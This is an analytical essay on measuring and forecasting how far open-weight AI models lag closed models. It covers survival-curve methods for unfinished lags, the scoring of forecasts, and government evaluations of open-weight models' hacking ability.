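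| Unofficial estimate, July 2026 | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 155.53 | 172 days, provisional |
| Epoch AI's September date for the closed crossing | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, as above | 228 days, provisional |

The mid-2026 entry stops on 16 June because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that day. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July. K3's preliminary score in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* has a 90% interval of 153.87 to 158.21, which includes the threshold. The article also ranks K3 above GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 155.85 in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, so the two sets of scores don't quite match.

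Some evidence suggests that an open-weight model has crossed the threshold. Mozilla put the gap between closed and open-weight models at five ECI points on 1 September, and Epoch AI's mid-2026 table listed two closed models at 161 or more. Subtracting five from 161 would put the best open-weight model at about 156, although the scores may have shifted between the two dates.

The closed date has moved as well. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5.2 Pro a score between 152 and 153, and later refits raised it until it passed 155 by 0.07 points in September. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* shows a more recent fit, which gives 157 to an OpenAI model released on the same day as GPT-5.2 Pro. This makes 11 December a much firmer date for the closed crossing than it was in September.

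But a refit can also move the open-weight date. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model a score of 152, about two points higher than in mid-2026, while the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. If GLM-5.2 rose as much as Opus 4.5, it would now score about 155 and might have ended the lag on 16 June, after 187 days. The 228-day figure should stay marked as provisional until both dates come from the same fit.

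The May entry is still correct, because a lag of 187 or 228 days is also a lag of more than 112 days. When an open-weight model later crosses the threshold, the observed lag replaces the lower bound without contradicting it. The old entry should stay in the file with its date so that readers can see what was known in May.

K3 also ended the lag on this scale only. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that an independent British test found K3 far behind frontier models at hacking, and that K3 is also weaker at mathematics. The rows for hacking and mathematics have to stay open until an open-weight model passes the relevant tests.

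### Averaging lags when some are unfinished

Suppose a researcher tracks six thresholds. Open-weight models reached four of them after 3, 4, 5 and 8 months. The other two are still unreached after 4 and 7 months.

Dropping the unfinished lags gives a mean of (3 + 4 + 5 + 8) / 4 = 5.0 months. Counting the two unfinished lags at their lower bounds, as if they had ended today, gives 31 / 6 = 5.17 months. Both results are too low. The first leaves out a lag that is already longer than three of the four finished ones, and the second leaves out the time that the two unfinished lags have yet to run.

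Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. Their method goes through the crossings in order. Each time *d* of the *n* thresholds still open are crossed, it multiplies the share left uncrossed by 1 − *d*/*n*.

| Months since closed crossing | Open just before | Crossed | Multiply by | Estimated share still uncrossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 66.7% |
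| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 44.4% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

At 4 months, one lag ends and the data check cuts off another. By convention the second still counts as open, because its crossing can only come later, so *n* is 5. Both then drop out, leaving three thresholds open just before month 5. The threshold last checked at 7 months counts at month 5 but not at month 8. Each unfinished lag therefore counts for exactly as long as someone observed it.

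The last column is the survival curve. It first falls to half or less at 5 months, which is the median lag. The mean is the area under the curve:

- months 0 to 3: 3 × 1 = 3.00
- months 3 to 4: 1 × 0.833 = 0.83
- months 4 to 5: 1 × 0.667 = 0.67
- months 5 to 8: 3 × 0.444 = 1.33

The total is 5.83 months, well above both simpler averages. Medical statisticians call this a restricted mean, because it counts time only up to a stated limit, here 8 months. The limit is needed when the longest lag in the data is unfinished, because the curve then never reaches zero and the data aren't enough to calculate an overall mean.

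The method assumes that unfinished lags will turn out like the lags that lasted at least as long. A calculation with weights shows this and gives the same answer. Each threshold starts with a weight of 1/6. The weight of the unfinished lag at 4 months is shared equally among the three longer lags, which gives each of them 2/9. The 2/9 from the unfinished lag at 7 months then goes to the longest lag, which ends up with 4/9. The weighted mean is 3 × 1/6 + 4 × 1/6 + 5 × 2/9 + 8 × 4/9, or 5.83 again.

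Six thresholds are far too few for a precise result. At month 5, the curve's estimate is 44%, with a standard error of 22 percentage points by the usual formula. The end of the curve depends on a single threshold. The number of thresholds still open should therefore appear beside the curve, as in some clinical trial reports.

### The case against synthetic completion dates

Filling each gap with an estimated date, so that every threshold has a start and an end, can add false events to the dataset. In the example, the obvious estimate is the 5.0-month average of the finished lags. For the threshold that has been open for 7 months, this puts the crossing two months before the present, although no open-weight model has reached it. The other open threshold gets a date one month in the future.

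The same thing could easily have happened with ECI 155. In May, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months, or six under its stricter rule. Adding four months to 5 February gives 5 June. By mid-June, a reader of the completed table would have believed that an open-weight model had crossed 155, when the best one, GLM-5.2, was more than two points below it. Adding six months gives 5 August, only nine days after K3's release, but in May no one could have known which average would come closer.

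The bias comes from using finished lags, which tend to be shorter, to estimate unfinished ones. Ignoring unfinished cases can also distort clinical trials. Grosser and colleagues show that a trial planned with performance measures that don't account for these censored cases would enrol too few patients to detect a treatment's effect reliably.

Filled-in dates also make the result look more precise than it is. The four finished lags have a mean of 5.0 months with a standard error of 1.08. Adding two invented lags of 5.0 months leaves the mean unchanged but cuts the standard error by more than a third, to 0.68, even though the invented lags add no information.

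The problem gets worse when other people use the file. An analyst who downloads six dates and finds an average of 5.0 months may think this confirms the original estimate, even though two of the dates were calculated from it. If the analyst then fits a trend and uses it to fill in the next batch of thresholds, the original estimate affects those dates too. Deleting the original estimate later doesn't correct the estimates that other people have already made from it.

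Environmental scientists had the same argument about pollution data. Laboratories can't measure concentrations below a certain limit, so they report them as, say, "less than 10". Many scientists replaced such values with half the limit. The statistician Dennis Helsel argued in *Fabricating data* (2006) that these substitutes can create false patterns and hide real ones. If better equipment lowers the limit from 10 to 2, for instance, the substitutes fall from 5 to 1, and the river seems to get cleaner even if nothing in it has changed. Helsel recommended methods from survival analysis, which use "less than 10" as it stands. A lag recorded as "more than 112 days" is the same kind of value, except that it gives a lower limit instead of an upper one.

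More careful guesses remove some of these faults. By the survival curve, a lag that has passed 4 months will last 7 months on average, and one that has passed 7 months will last 8. Filling in those values gives a mean of 5.83 months, the same as before. But the mean matches only because the guesses come from the survival curve, so they add nothing to it. Anyone who looks up either threshold will also still find a made-up date for a crossing that nobody observed.

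### Charts that need a complete row

A row for a threshold that hasn't been reached can be complete without an invented crossing date. It needs one column for the days observed and one for whether the lag has ended, and standard software for survival analysis takes exactly these two columns. Some charting software may be unable to plot a row with no end date, or may drop it without warning, but a bar chart can show the 112 days as a bar with an arrow at its end. The study of 17 benchmarks similarly uses dashed arrows for thresholds that are still open. If readers also want a predicted date, it can go in a separate column, with the method and the day of the prediction.

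A stronger form of the objection is that estimated values sometimes improve an analysis. In *From Multi-site Kaplan–Meier Curves to Evidence Synthesis*, Yao, Islam and colleagues (2026) simulated reviews that combined 30 clinical trials, 80% of which didn't report the needed measure of the treatment's effect. Leaving those trials out gave a typical error of 0.085 in the combined result. Reconstructing their data from published survival curves cut the error to about 0.036.

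But those trials had finished collecting their data, and the published curves contained much of the missing information. No such record exists for a threshold that no open-weight model has crossed. Yao and colleagues note that even for the trials, the standard errors left out the uncertainty of the reconstruction.

Their result is a better argument for estimating missing scores. If Epoch AI hasn't scored a model but other benchmark results exist, a researcher can estimate its score and mark it as an estimate, as happened with Kimi K3. People can already test such a model, so they can check the estimate right away.

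### Whether a backward-looking lag avoids the problem

According to the study of 17 benchmarks, thresholds that no open-weight model has reached don't bias its estimate of the current lag, because it dates each lag by its end, when an open-weight model reaches the threshold.

Dating each lag by the closed model that started it creates a serious problem. The most recent part of the chart would contain only short lags, because the long ones wouldn't have ended yet. The lag would therefore seem to shrink towards the present no matter when someone drew the chart. Dating each lag by when it ended avoids this, because later releases can't add to the lags that ended in a given month, such as January 2025.

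The average lag for thresholds that open-weight models reach today can differ from the average for thresholds that closed models have just crossed. Suppose closed models cross two new thresholds every month, and open-weight models have always reached each one 4 months later. Starting in January, one of each month's two new thresholds takes 12 months instead, so the average lag for new thresholds doubles to 8 months. But open-weight models don't reach the first slow threshold until the following January. Until then, the average of completed lags stays at 4 months, while the number of slow thresholds not yet reached grows to 12.

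The method therefore measures the lag fairly over time, but it can be late in showing a slowdown. It can also be late in showing a speedup, because old, slow thresholds keep the average high for a while after lags get shorter. A threshold that no open-weight model ever reaches never enters the average. A list of the private-benchmark thresholds that open-weight models have not yet reached, with the time since a frontier model reached each one, would help to show whether the study's figure of 8 to 10 months is already out of date. If many had gone unmatched for more than 10 months, the lag would probably be growing.

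### Where the survival curve can mislead

A survival curve uses unfinished lags properly only if certain assumptions hold, and data on AI models strain several of them.

**One release can end several lags.** In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, the first closed models to reach 153, 154 and 155 came out on 18 November, 11 December and 5 February. The best open-weight model then scored 152.72. If Moonshot's K3 was the next open-weight model to beat that, and its score of 155.53 is right, it ended lags of 251, 228 and 172 days on the same day. With a threshold at every tenth of a point, it would have ended 28 lags. The extra lags add almost no information because they all depend on K3's release date, but the usual formulas treat them as independent and give a much narrower margin of error.

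One remedy is to keep a single row for each pair of closed and open-weight models. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole releases, so that all the lags that one model ended stay together. Spacing thresholds widely also helps, although K3's jump shows that even one-point steps can be too fine.

**Unfinished lags may belong to harder thresholds.** Grosser and colleagues state that the models they compare assume that, once known differences between patients are taken into account, the time to diagnosis does not depend on when observation stops. Researchers usually check all their thresholds on the same day, so the thresholds that closed models crossed most recently have been observed for the shortest time. On a rising index, these are also the highest thresholds. If higher thresholds take longer to reach, the curve underestimates their lags. In the six-lag example, if the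 two unfinished lags eventually ended at 12 and 14 months, the true mean would be 7.67 months, not 5.83.

Decisions about testing can bias the curve in either direction. If testers give up on a hard benchmark because every open-weight model fails it, observation stops early for the thresholds with the longest lags, and the estimated lag is too short. If they retire a test because all the leading models are near the maximum, observation may stop just before an open-weight model would have crossed, and the estimate is too long. The reason testing stopped is therefore worth recording. With enough data, a researcher can also draw separate curves for older and newer thresholds, or for public and private benchmarks. Better arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, since Yao and colleagues note that this kind of bias remains even after a perfect reconstruction of trial data.

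**Open-weight models may never reach some thresholds.** The leading open-weight developers could stop publishing weights, or a skill could depend on data that only closed developers have. By contrast, people with at least 40 repeats in the Huntington gene have a greater than 90% chance of eventually meeting the criteria for diagnosis, so most who haven't yet met them will if they live long enough.

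Statisticians handle this with a "cure" model, named after patients who will never relapse. Let *π* be the share of thresholds that open-weight models will eventually cross, and *F*(*t*) the share of those that they cross within *t* months. The chance of each kind of observation is then:

- crossed between months *a* and *b*: *π* × [*F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)]
- still open at month *t*: (1 − *π*) + *π* × [1 − *F*(*t*)]

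The second line has two parts because a threshold that is still open may be crossed later or never. Suppose open-weight models never cross 20% of thresholds and cross three quarters of the others within 7 months. The chance that a threshold is still open at 7 months is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. Thresholds that will never be crossed make up half of that 0.40, so a threshold still open at 7 months has a 50% chance of never being crossed.

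In practice, *π* is hard to estimate. Lei and Huang use a similar model, but they can tell which group a case belongs to because a separate run shows whether the stronger AI model completed the task. Thresholds have no such label. The best evidence would be several thresholds that stay unreached long after the longest finished lag, so that the survival curve flattens out above zero. The six-lag example has none. If some thresholds are never crossed, the mean lag has no finite value, but the median still exists as long as open-weight models eventually reach more than half of the thresholds.

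No check can establish that open-weight models will never reach a threshold, so "never" shouldn't be an entry. If a benchmark closes before any open-weight model reaches the threshold, the lag is right-censored at the last date for which the results rule out a crossing.

### A model row for an unfinished lag

An unfinished row needs the same fields as the finished one for ECI 150, plus the ended-or-not value, the best open-weight score so far and any plausible models without a score. The open-weight date stays empty until a crossing. This is the May entry for ECI 155, with Pro versions and previews included and central estimates used for every score:

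| Threshold and data | First closed crossing | First open-weight crossing | Lag | Ended (*Δ*) | Last check | Best open-weight score | Plausible models without a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI of at least 155, Epoch AI's table of May 2026 | 5 February 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex (155.89) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.28) | – | more than 112 days | 0 | 28 May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 24 April 2026; if not ruled out, more than 78 days |

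## Forecasting when an unreached threshold will be crossed

The May entry for ECI 155, "more than 112 days", is an observation. A forecast gives a probability for each possible crossing date, as of a stated day, given that no open-weight model has yet crossed the threshold. A forecast entered only as "August 2026" would omit the day it was made and the forecaster's confidence. The day matters because each month without a crossing is new evidence, so forecasts made in June and October can differ even if both are well reasoned.

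### From past lags to a chance of crossing

Let *S*(*t*) be the survival curve, the share of thresholds still uncrossed after *t* months. For a threshold that has already been open for *t* months, the chance of a crossing in the next *s* months is

chance = 1 − *S*(*t* + *s*) / *S*(*t*)

Dividing by *S*(*t*) excludes the thresholds that open-weight models crossed before month *t*. If 60% of thresholds are still uncrossed after 4 months and 45% after 7, a threshold uncrossed at month 4 has a 1 − 45/60 = 25% chance of being crossed in the next three months.

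In the earlier example, four lags ended after 3, 4, 5 and 8 months, and two were unfinished at 4 and 7 months. The step-shaped survival curve gives the threshold at 4 months a 33% chance of being crossed in the next three months. It gives the threshold at 7 months a 100% chance, because the curve drops to zero at month 8. The 100% figure depends on a single lag, so forecasters usually fit a smooth curve that continues past the longest lag in the data.

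The simplest smooth curve assumes a constant rate. Finished or not, the six lags add up to 31 months of waiting, and there were 4 crossings, so the rate is 4/31, or 0.129 a month. The survival curve is then exp(−0.129*t*), and the chance of a crossing in the next three months is

1 − exp(−0.129 × 3) = 32%

The time already waited cancels out, so the answer is the same at 4 months and at 7. The median remaining wait is always 5.4 months, so a forecaster who uses this curve will move the median date one day later for every day without a crossing. These revisions follow from the assumption, though they can look like making excuses. The forecaster should keep each version on file with its date.

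Four crossings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A rough 95% range is 0.048 to 0.344 a month, which puts the chance of a crossing within three months between 14% and 64%.

### Rising and falling rates

A constant rate implies that an unreached threshold is as likely to be crossed in the eighth month as in the first. This is doubtful because followers need time to train a model, and none in the example crossed a threshold in under three months. The rate may therefore rise as the wait gets longer.

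The average rate can also fall if some thresholds are much harder than others. Suppose half are easy, with a rate of 0.4 a month, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.05 a month. The average starts at 0.225. After 7 months, most of the uncrossed thresholds are hard ones, so the average has dropped to 0.078 even though no individual threshold has become harder.

The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, covers all three cases:

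*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. For a given *k*, the best-fitting *λ*^*k* is the sum of *t*^*k* over all six lags, divided by the four crossings. These are the resulting chances of a crossing in the next three months:

| Rate | Open for 4 months | Open for 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = 0.5) | 17% | 14% |
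| Constant (*k* = 1) | 32% | 32% |
| Rising (*k* = 2) | 52% | 68% |

The six lags are about seven times as likely under the rising rate as under the constant one. This favors the rising rate, but there is too little data to rule out the others.

Events unrelated to how long a threshold has been open can also change the rate. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report that limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and lengthen Moonshot's release gap from six months to 12 or more. If that happens, a rate estimated from the first half of 2026 will be too high.

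A general monthly rate can be too low when a developer has already said it will release a model's weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 as a service in November 2026 and, according to Simon Willison (2026), promised to publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening", without giving a date. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching it as a service, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 after 14 days. If GLM-5.4 already scores above a threshold, the remaining wait depends mostly on Z.ai's safety work, and a general rate of 0.129 a month is the wrong basis for a forecast.

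### A crossing and a vanishing gap

To cross a fixed threshold, open-weight models only have to improve. To close the gap, they have to catch closed models that are also improving. The forward-looking lag, *G* / *o*, depends only on the gap *G* and the open-weight frontier's yearly rise *o*. The closed frontier's yearly rise *c* matters as well for the other forecast:

time until the gap vanishes = *G* / (*o* − *c*), if *o* is larger than *c*

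If the gap is 8 points, *o* is 18 and *c* is 14, open-weight models reach today's closed frontier in just over five months but take two years to close the gap. If *o* is 10 instead, they still reach today's closed frontier, but the gap grows by 4 points a year.

In June, Jamie Dborin of the company Doubleword projected that open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin contrasted that date with the average lag over 18 benchmarks, which had stayed flat. That average combined opposite trends. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to a month or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. The 18 benchmarks also included both the overall index and its coding, mathematics and agentic sub-indexes, so some results counted more than once.

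The zero-gap forecast was wrong, since Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December. The flat average of just under five months was closer but still nearly two months too long, though an average over separate tests may not be comparable with a single index.

The index behind the forecast had also changed. Artificial Analysis replaced the version that Dborin used with v4.2, then v4.3, and on 27 October v5. On v4.3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leading closed model. On v5, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, the same model was 12 points behind the same leader, 46 to 58. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* has since given that newer model a score of 65, so by early December the gap was about 19 points. (EconoTimes still gave it as 11 to 12 on 4 December, apparently without counting Fable 5.2.)

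Some of the earlier narrowing probably happened because the leaders had little room left to improve on saturated tests. In v5, 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers, and the new tests are harder. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

On one of v5's nine tests, though, the gap had already closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, and its weights came out eight days after Artificial Analysis reported the result. A forecast that "the gap will close" therefore has to specify the test and its version. If the tester might retire that version, the forecast also needs a rule for that case.

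A straight line is a poor model for this kind of forecast. If Dborin's line had been right in December, it would have predicted a negative lag in January. A backward-looking lag can't be negative, so the decline would have to level off at some point, and a line fitted to earlier data can't show where.

### Forecasts for Mythos-class models

Other forecasts from 2026 are about fixed levels of ability, which makes them easier to check. In June, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, forecast that open-weight models of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview would arrive in four to eight months. In July, the blogger solresol forecast when such abilities would reach open-weight models and then consumer graphics cards. Saagar Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* and Ahmad Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) make forecasts only about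 small models.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dborin | open-weight lag reaches zero on the Intelligence Index | 3 December 2026 | missed |
| Mollick | open-weight model of Mythos class | four to eight months | met on general ability, pending on hacking |
| solresol | open-weight models capable of cyber warfare or advanced biological research | April to August 2027 | pending |
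| Osman | model as good as GLM-5.2 on one 32 GB RTX 5090 | late 2027 | pending |
| solresol | Mythos-class model on a consumer graphics card | 2028, perhaps 2029 | pending |
| Pateder | model as good as Claude Fable 5 in 16 GB of memory | early 2029 | pending |

Whether Mollick's forecast was right depends on which ability "Mythos class" refers to. For general ability, Claude Fable 5 can stand in for Mythos Preview, which has no score on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 on that index, since no closed model before Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, within Mollick's range.

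The evidence on hacking is less favourable. Anthropic tested several models on 100 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in compiled programs. It reported, in a passage quoted by Willison, that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The difference between 4% and 6% is small for a test of this size, but under a strict rule that requires an equal or higher score, GLM-5.3 didn't reach Mythos Preview's level. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored higher than the later Mythos 5. Someone judging the forecast by CyberGym alone would date the crossing to 28 August.

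The forecast's end date also depends on the starting day. Eight months end on 7 December 2026 if counted from Mythos Preview's limited release on 7 April, and in February 2027 if counted from the forecast in June. Kimi's release falls within both ranges, so the result for general ability is the same either way. For hacking, the forecast has either two days or more than two months left, depending on which starting day is used.

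solresol built the longer forecasts by adding delays together. The first step assumes that OpenAI and Google will match Mythos by the end of 2026. Open-weight models follow 4 to 8 months later, and models for consumer graphics cards 10 to 20 months after that, for a total of 14 to 28 months.

Adding the ends of the ranges assumes that both delays are short together or long together. If each range were an independent 80% interval, the total would have an 80% interval of about 16 to 26 months. But the two delays probably aren't independent, since a shortage of chips or a change in Chinese policy could lengthen both, so the wider range may be better. The start of the forecast is its weaker part, because GLM-5.3's results suggest that open-weight models were already close to Mythos Preview at hacking in September 2026, seven months before the range for open-weight models begins. Solresol also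 admits to being "demonstrably terrible at forecasting" and tending to be too conservative.

Osman specifies the capability, the card and the date, and makes clear that the forecast is about a future model, not a compressed copy of GLM-5.2. The forecast may come true a year early. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough for the card, came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. It still scored lower, though, and compression could widen the gap. The forecast remains pending until someone tests a candidate on such a card.

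Pateder's date is much later, more than two and a half years after Fable 5's release, mainly because 16 GB is so little memory. Even a compressed 27-billion-parameter model would leave almost none for the text it is processing or for the laptop's other software. Pateder assumes laptops won't improve and calls the estimate conservative. The estimate covers only benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months. Artificial Analysis has since replaced Pateder's preferred measure, version 4 of the Intelligence Index, so whoever settles this forecast in 2029 will have to test Fable 5 and the new model on the same version.

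### Scoring a forecast before the crossing

A forecast can be scored before the threshold is crossed. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the threshold still being uncrossed on the day of the check. A probability of 100% scores 0, the best possible score, and lower probabilities give increasingly negative scores. Once the threshold is crossed, the score uses the probability the forecaster gave to the period in which the crossing happened.

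Suppose three forecasters each use one of the curves above for a threshold that has been open for 4 months. The threshold is still open at month 7, and an open-weight model crosses it the next month.

| Rate | Chance of "not yet" at month 7 | Score at month 7 | Chance of a crossing between months 7 and 8 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 83% | −0.19 | 4.4% | −3.13 |
| Constant | 68% | −0.39 | 8.2% | −2.50 |
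| Rising | 48% | −0.74 | 13.6% | −1.99 |

At month 7 the ranking is reversed, and the forecaster with the falling rate is ahead only because they expected a long wait. Someone who predicted that the threshold would never be crossed would have a perfect score at month 7 and the worst possible score a month later. Interim scores are therefore provisional, and are more informative when averaged over many thresholds of different ages.

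Waiting until every forecast resolves would avoid this bias, but leaving out pending forecasts in the meantime creates the opposite one. The first forecasts to resolve are for thresholds that open-weight models crossed quickly, so forecasters who expected short lags would look more accurate than they are. Dropping unfinished lags from an average biases it toward short lags in the same way.

None of the forecasts in the earlier table comes with a full set of probabilities, which limits how well anyone can score them. If Mollick's four to eight months was an 80% range with 10% on either side, and the count started in June, then "not yet" on hacking had a probability between 10% and 90% on 5 December. By the end of February that probability will be 10%, and the forecast would lose 2.3 points if the threshold still hasn't been crossed. Pateder's forecast can't gain or lose much yet, because anyone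 who expects a crossing in early 2029 would have been nearly certain of "not yet" in December 2026.

### If a planner needs one date

People who have to set a budget or schedule a software upgrade often object that they can't put a probability distribution in a calendar. They do need a date, but the right one depends on the decision, and the most likely date is often wrong for it. A forecaster can instead give a few quantiles, which are dates by which a crossing has a stated chance of having happened, along with the chance of no crossing by the end of the planning period. For the threshold that has been open for 4 months, the remaining waits are:

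| Rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Still open after 12 more months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1.5 months | 14.7 months | 91 months | 55% |
| Constant | 0.8 months | 5.4 months | 17.8 months | 21% |
| Rising | 0.6 months | 2.9 months | 6.9 months | under 1% |

The planner can then choose a date by weighing the harm of being early against the harm of being late. If each month of being unprepared is as bad as each month of being ready too soon, the best date is the median. If being late is nine times as bad, the best date is the one by which the threshold has a 10% chance of being crossed, because the right probability is the monthly harm of being early divided by the sum of the two monthly harms, or 1/(1 + 9). With a constant rate, that moves the deadline from 5.4 months away to less than one.

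The 10% dates in the table are within a month of each other, so a cautious planner can act on them without deciding which curve is right. The 90% dates range from 7 months to more than 7 years, so a plan based on one of them depends mostly on the choice of curve.

For some thresholds, a late quantile may not exist. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that open-weight models will never cross a threshold, there is no date by which a crossing is 90% likely. The entry for that quantile should then be "none", with the 20% chance of no crossing beside it.

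## How much time defenders have before hacking capabilities can be downloaded

Security teams are among the planners who most need such dates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the lag in hacking ability as "preparation time" for defenders. The argument has four premises:

- Open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability a measurable time after closed ones.
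- The delay holds for the newest capabilities too.
- Releasing the weights removes safeguards that would have hindered attackers.
- Defenders can use the interval to make their systems safer.

### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 are suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 require at least ten years of security experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

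AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

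Together these results give AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. The lag was 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the new range describes only the model that did better on the network. The other model, V4-Pro, did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for hacking, so V4-Pro's lag was more than seven months. If V4-Pro was the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in April, AISI would have reported a longer lag in May than it did in July.

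The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 after downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, which avoids the hosting faults that may have lowered open-weight scores on other private tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months.

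Another study measured hacking ability by the length of tasks that models can complete, as METR does for software. Ten security professionals helped calibrate how long each of the study's 291 tasks takes a person. According to Jack Clark's summary, quoted on the website 4o4-ai, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

The most recent estimate based on many tests uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks in the same way as the general index. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, and Barry and a colleague found that the best closed models had reached that level 6 to 7 months earlier.

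| Test | Open-weight model | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
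| Task length | GLM-5 | closed frontier | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

The table supports a delay of roughly four to seven months for the best open-weight model available at the time. The lags for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from different tests, so the longer lag for GLM-5.3 doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer.

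### Why Z.ai's figures suggest no delay at all

By contrast, Z.ai's own results put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

The two results are compatible because CyberGym no longer separates the best models well. It gives a model the description of a known flaw in a program and checks whether the model can make the program crash. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to work from, and it suspects that the benchmark is "essentially saturated" even after correcting for this. A 0.7-point lead on such a test is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

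Harder tests leave more room between models. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real flaws in a browser component, CAISI measured these results:

| Model | Class | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 21.4% |

Yet SecureWorld claimed in the headline of its *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and open-weight models seem to have caught up sooner at finding flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Naming the test is therefore even more important when giving a date for "Mythos-level hacking" than when giving one for general ability.

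### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

In July, AISI warned against using its figure of 4 to 7 months to predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. Both were unusually large jumps in capability. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

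A jump like that can lengthen the delay. If closed models improve steadily and open-weight models follow 6 to 7 months behind, a capability that arrives 7 months ahead of that trend takes 13 to 14 months to reach open-weight models. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant May or June 2027.

This looked plausible in July. Four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes released a joint test of the model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), while leading US models averaged 76.2%.

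Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models were about equally good on three new simulated networks. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level and concludes that the gap it measured in July has "broadly held".

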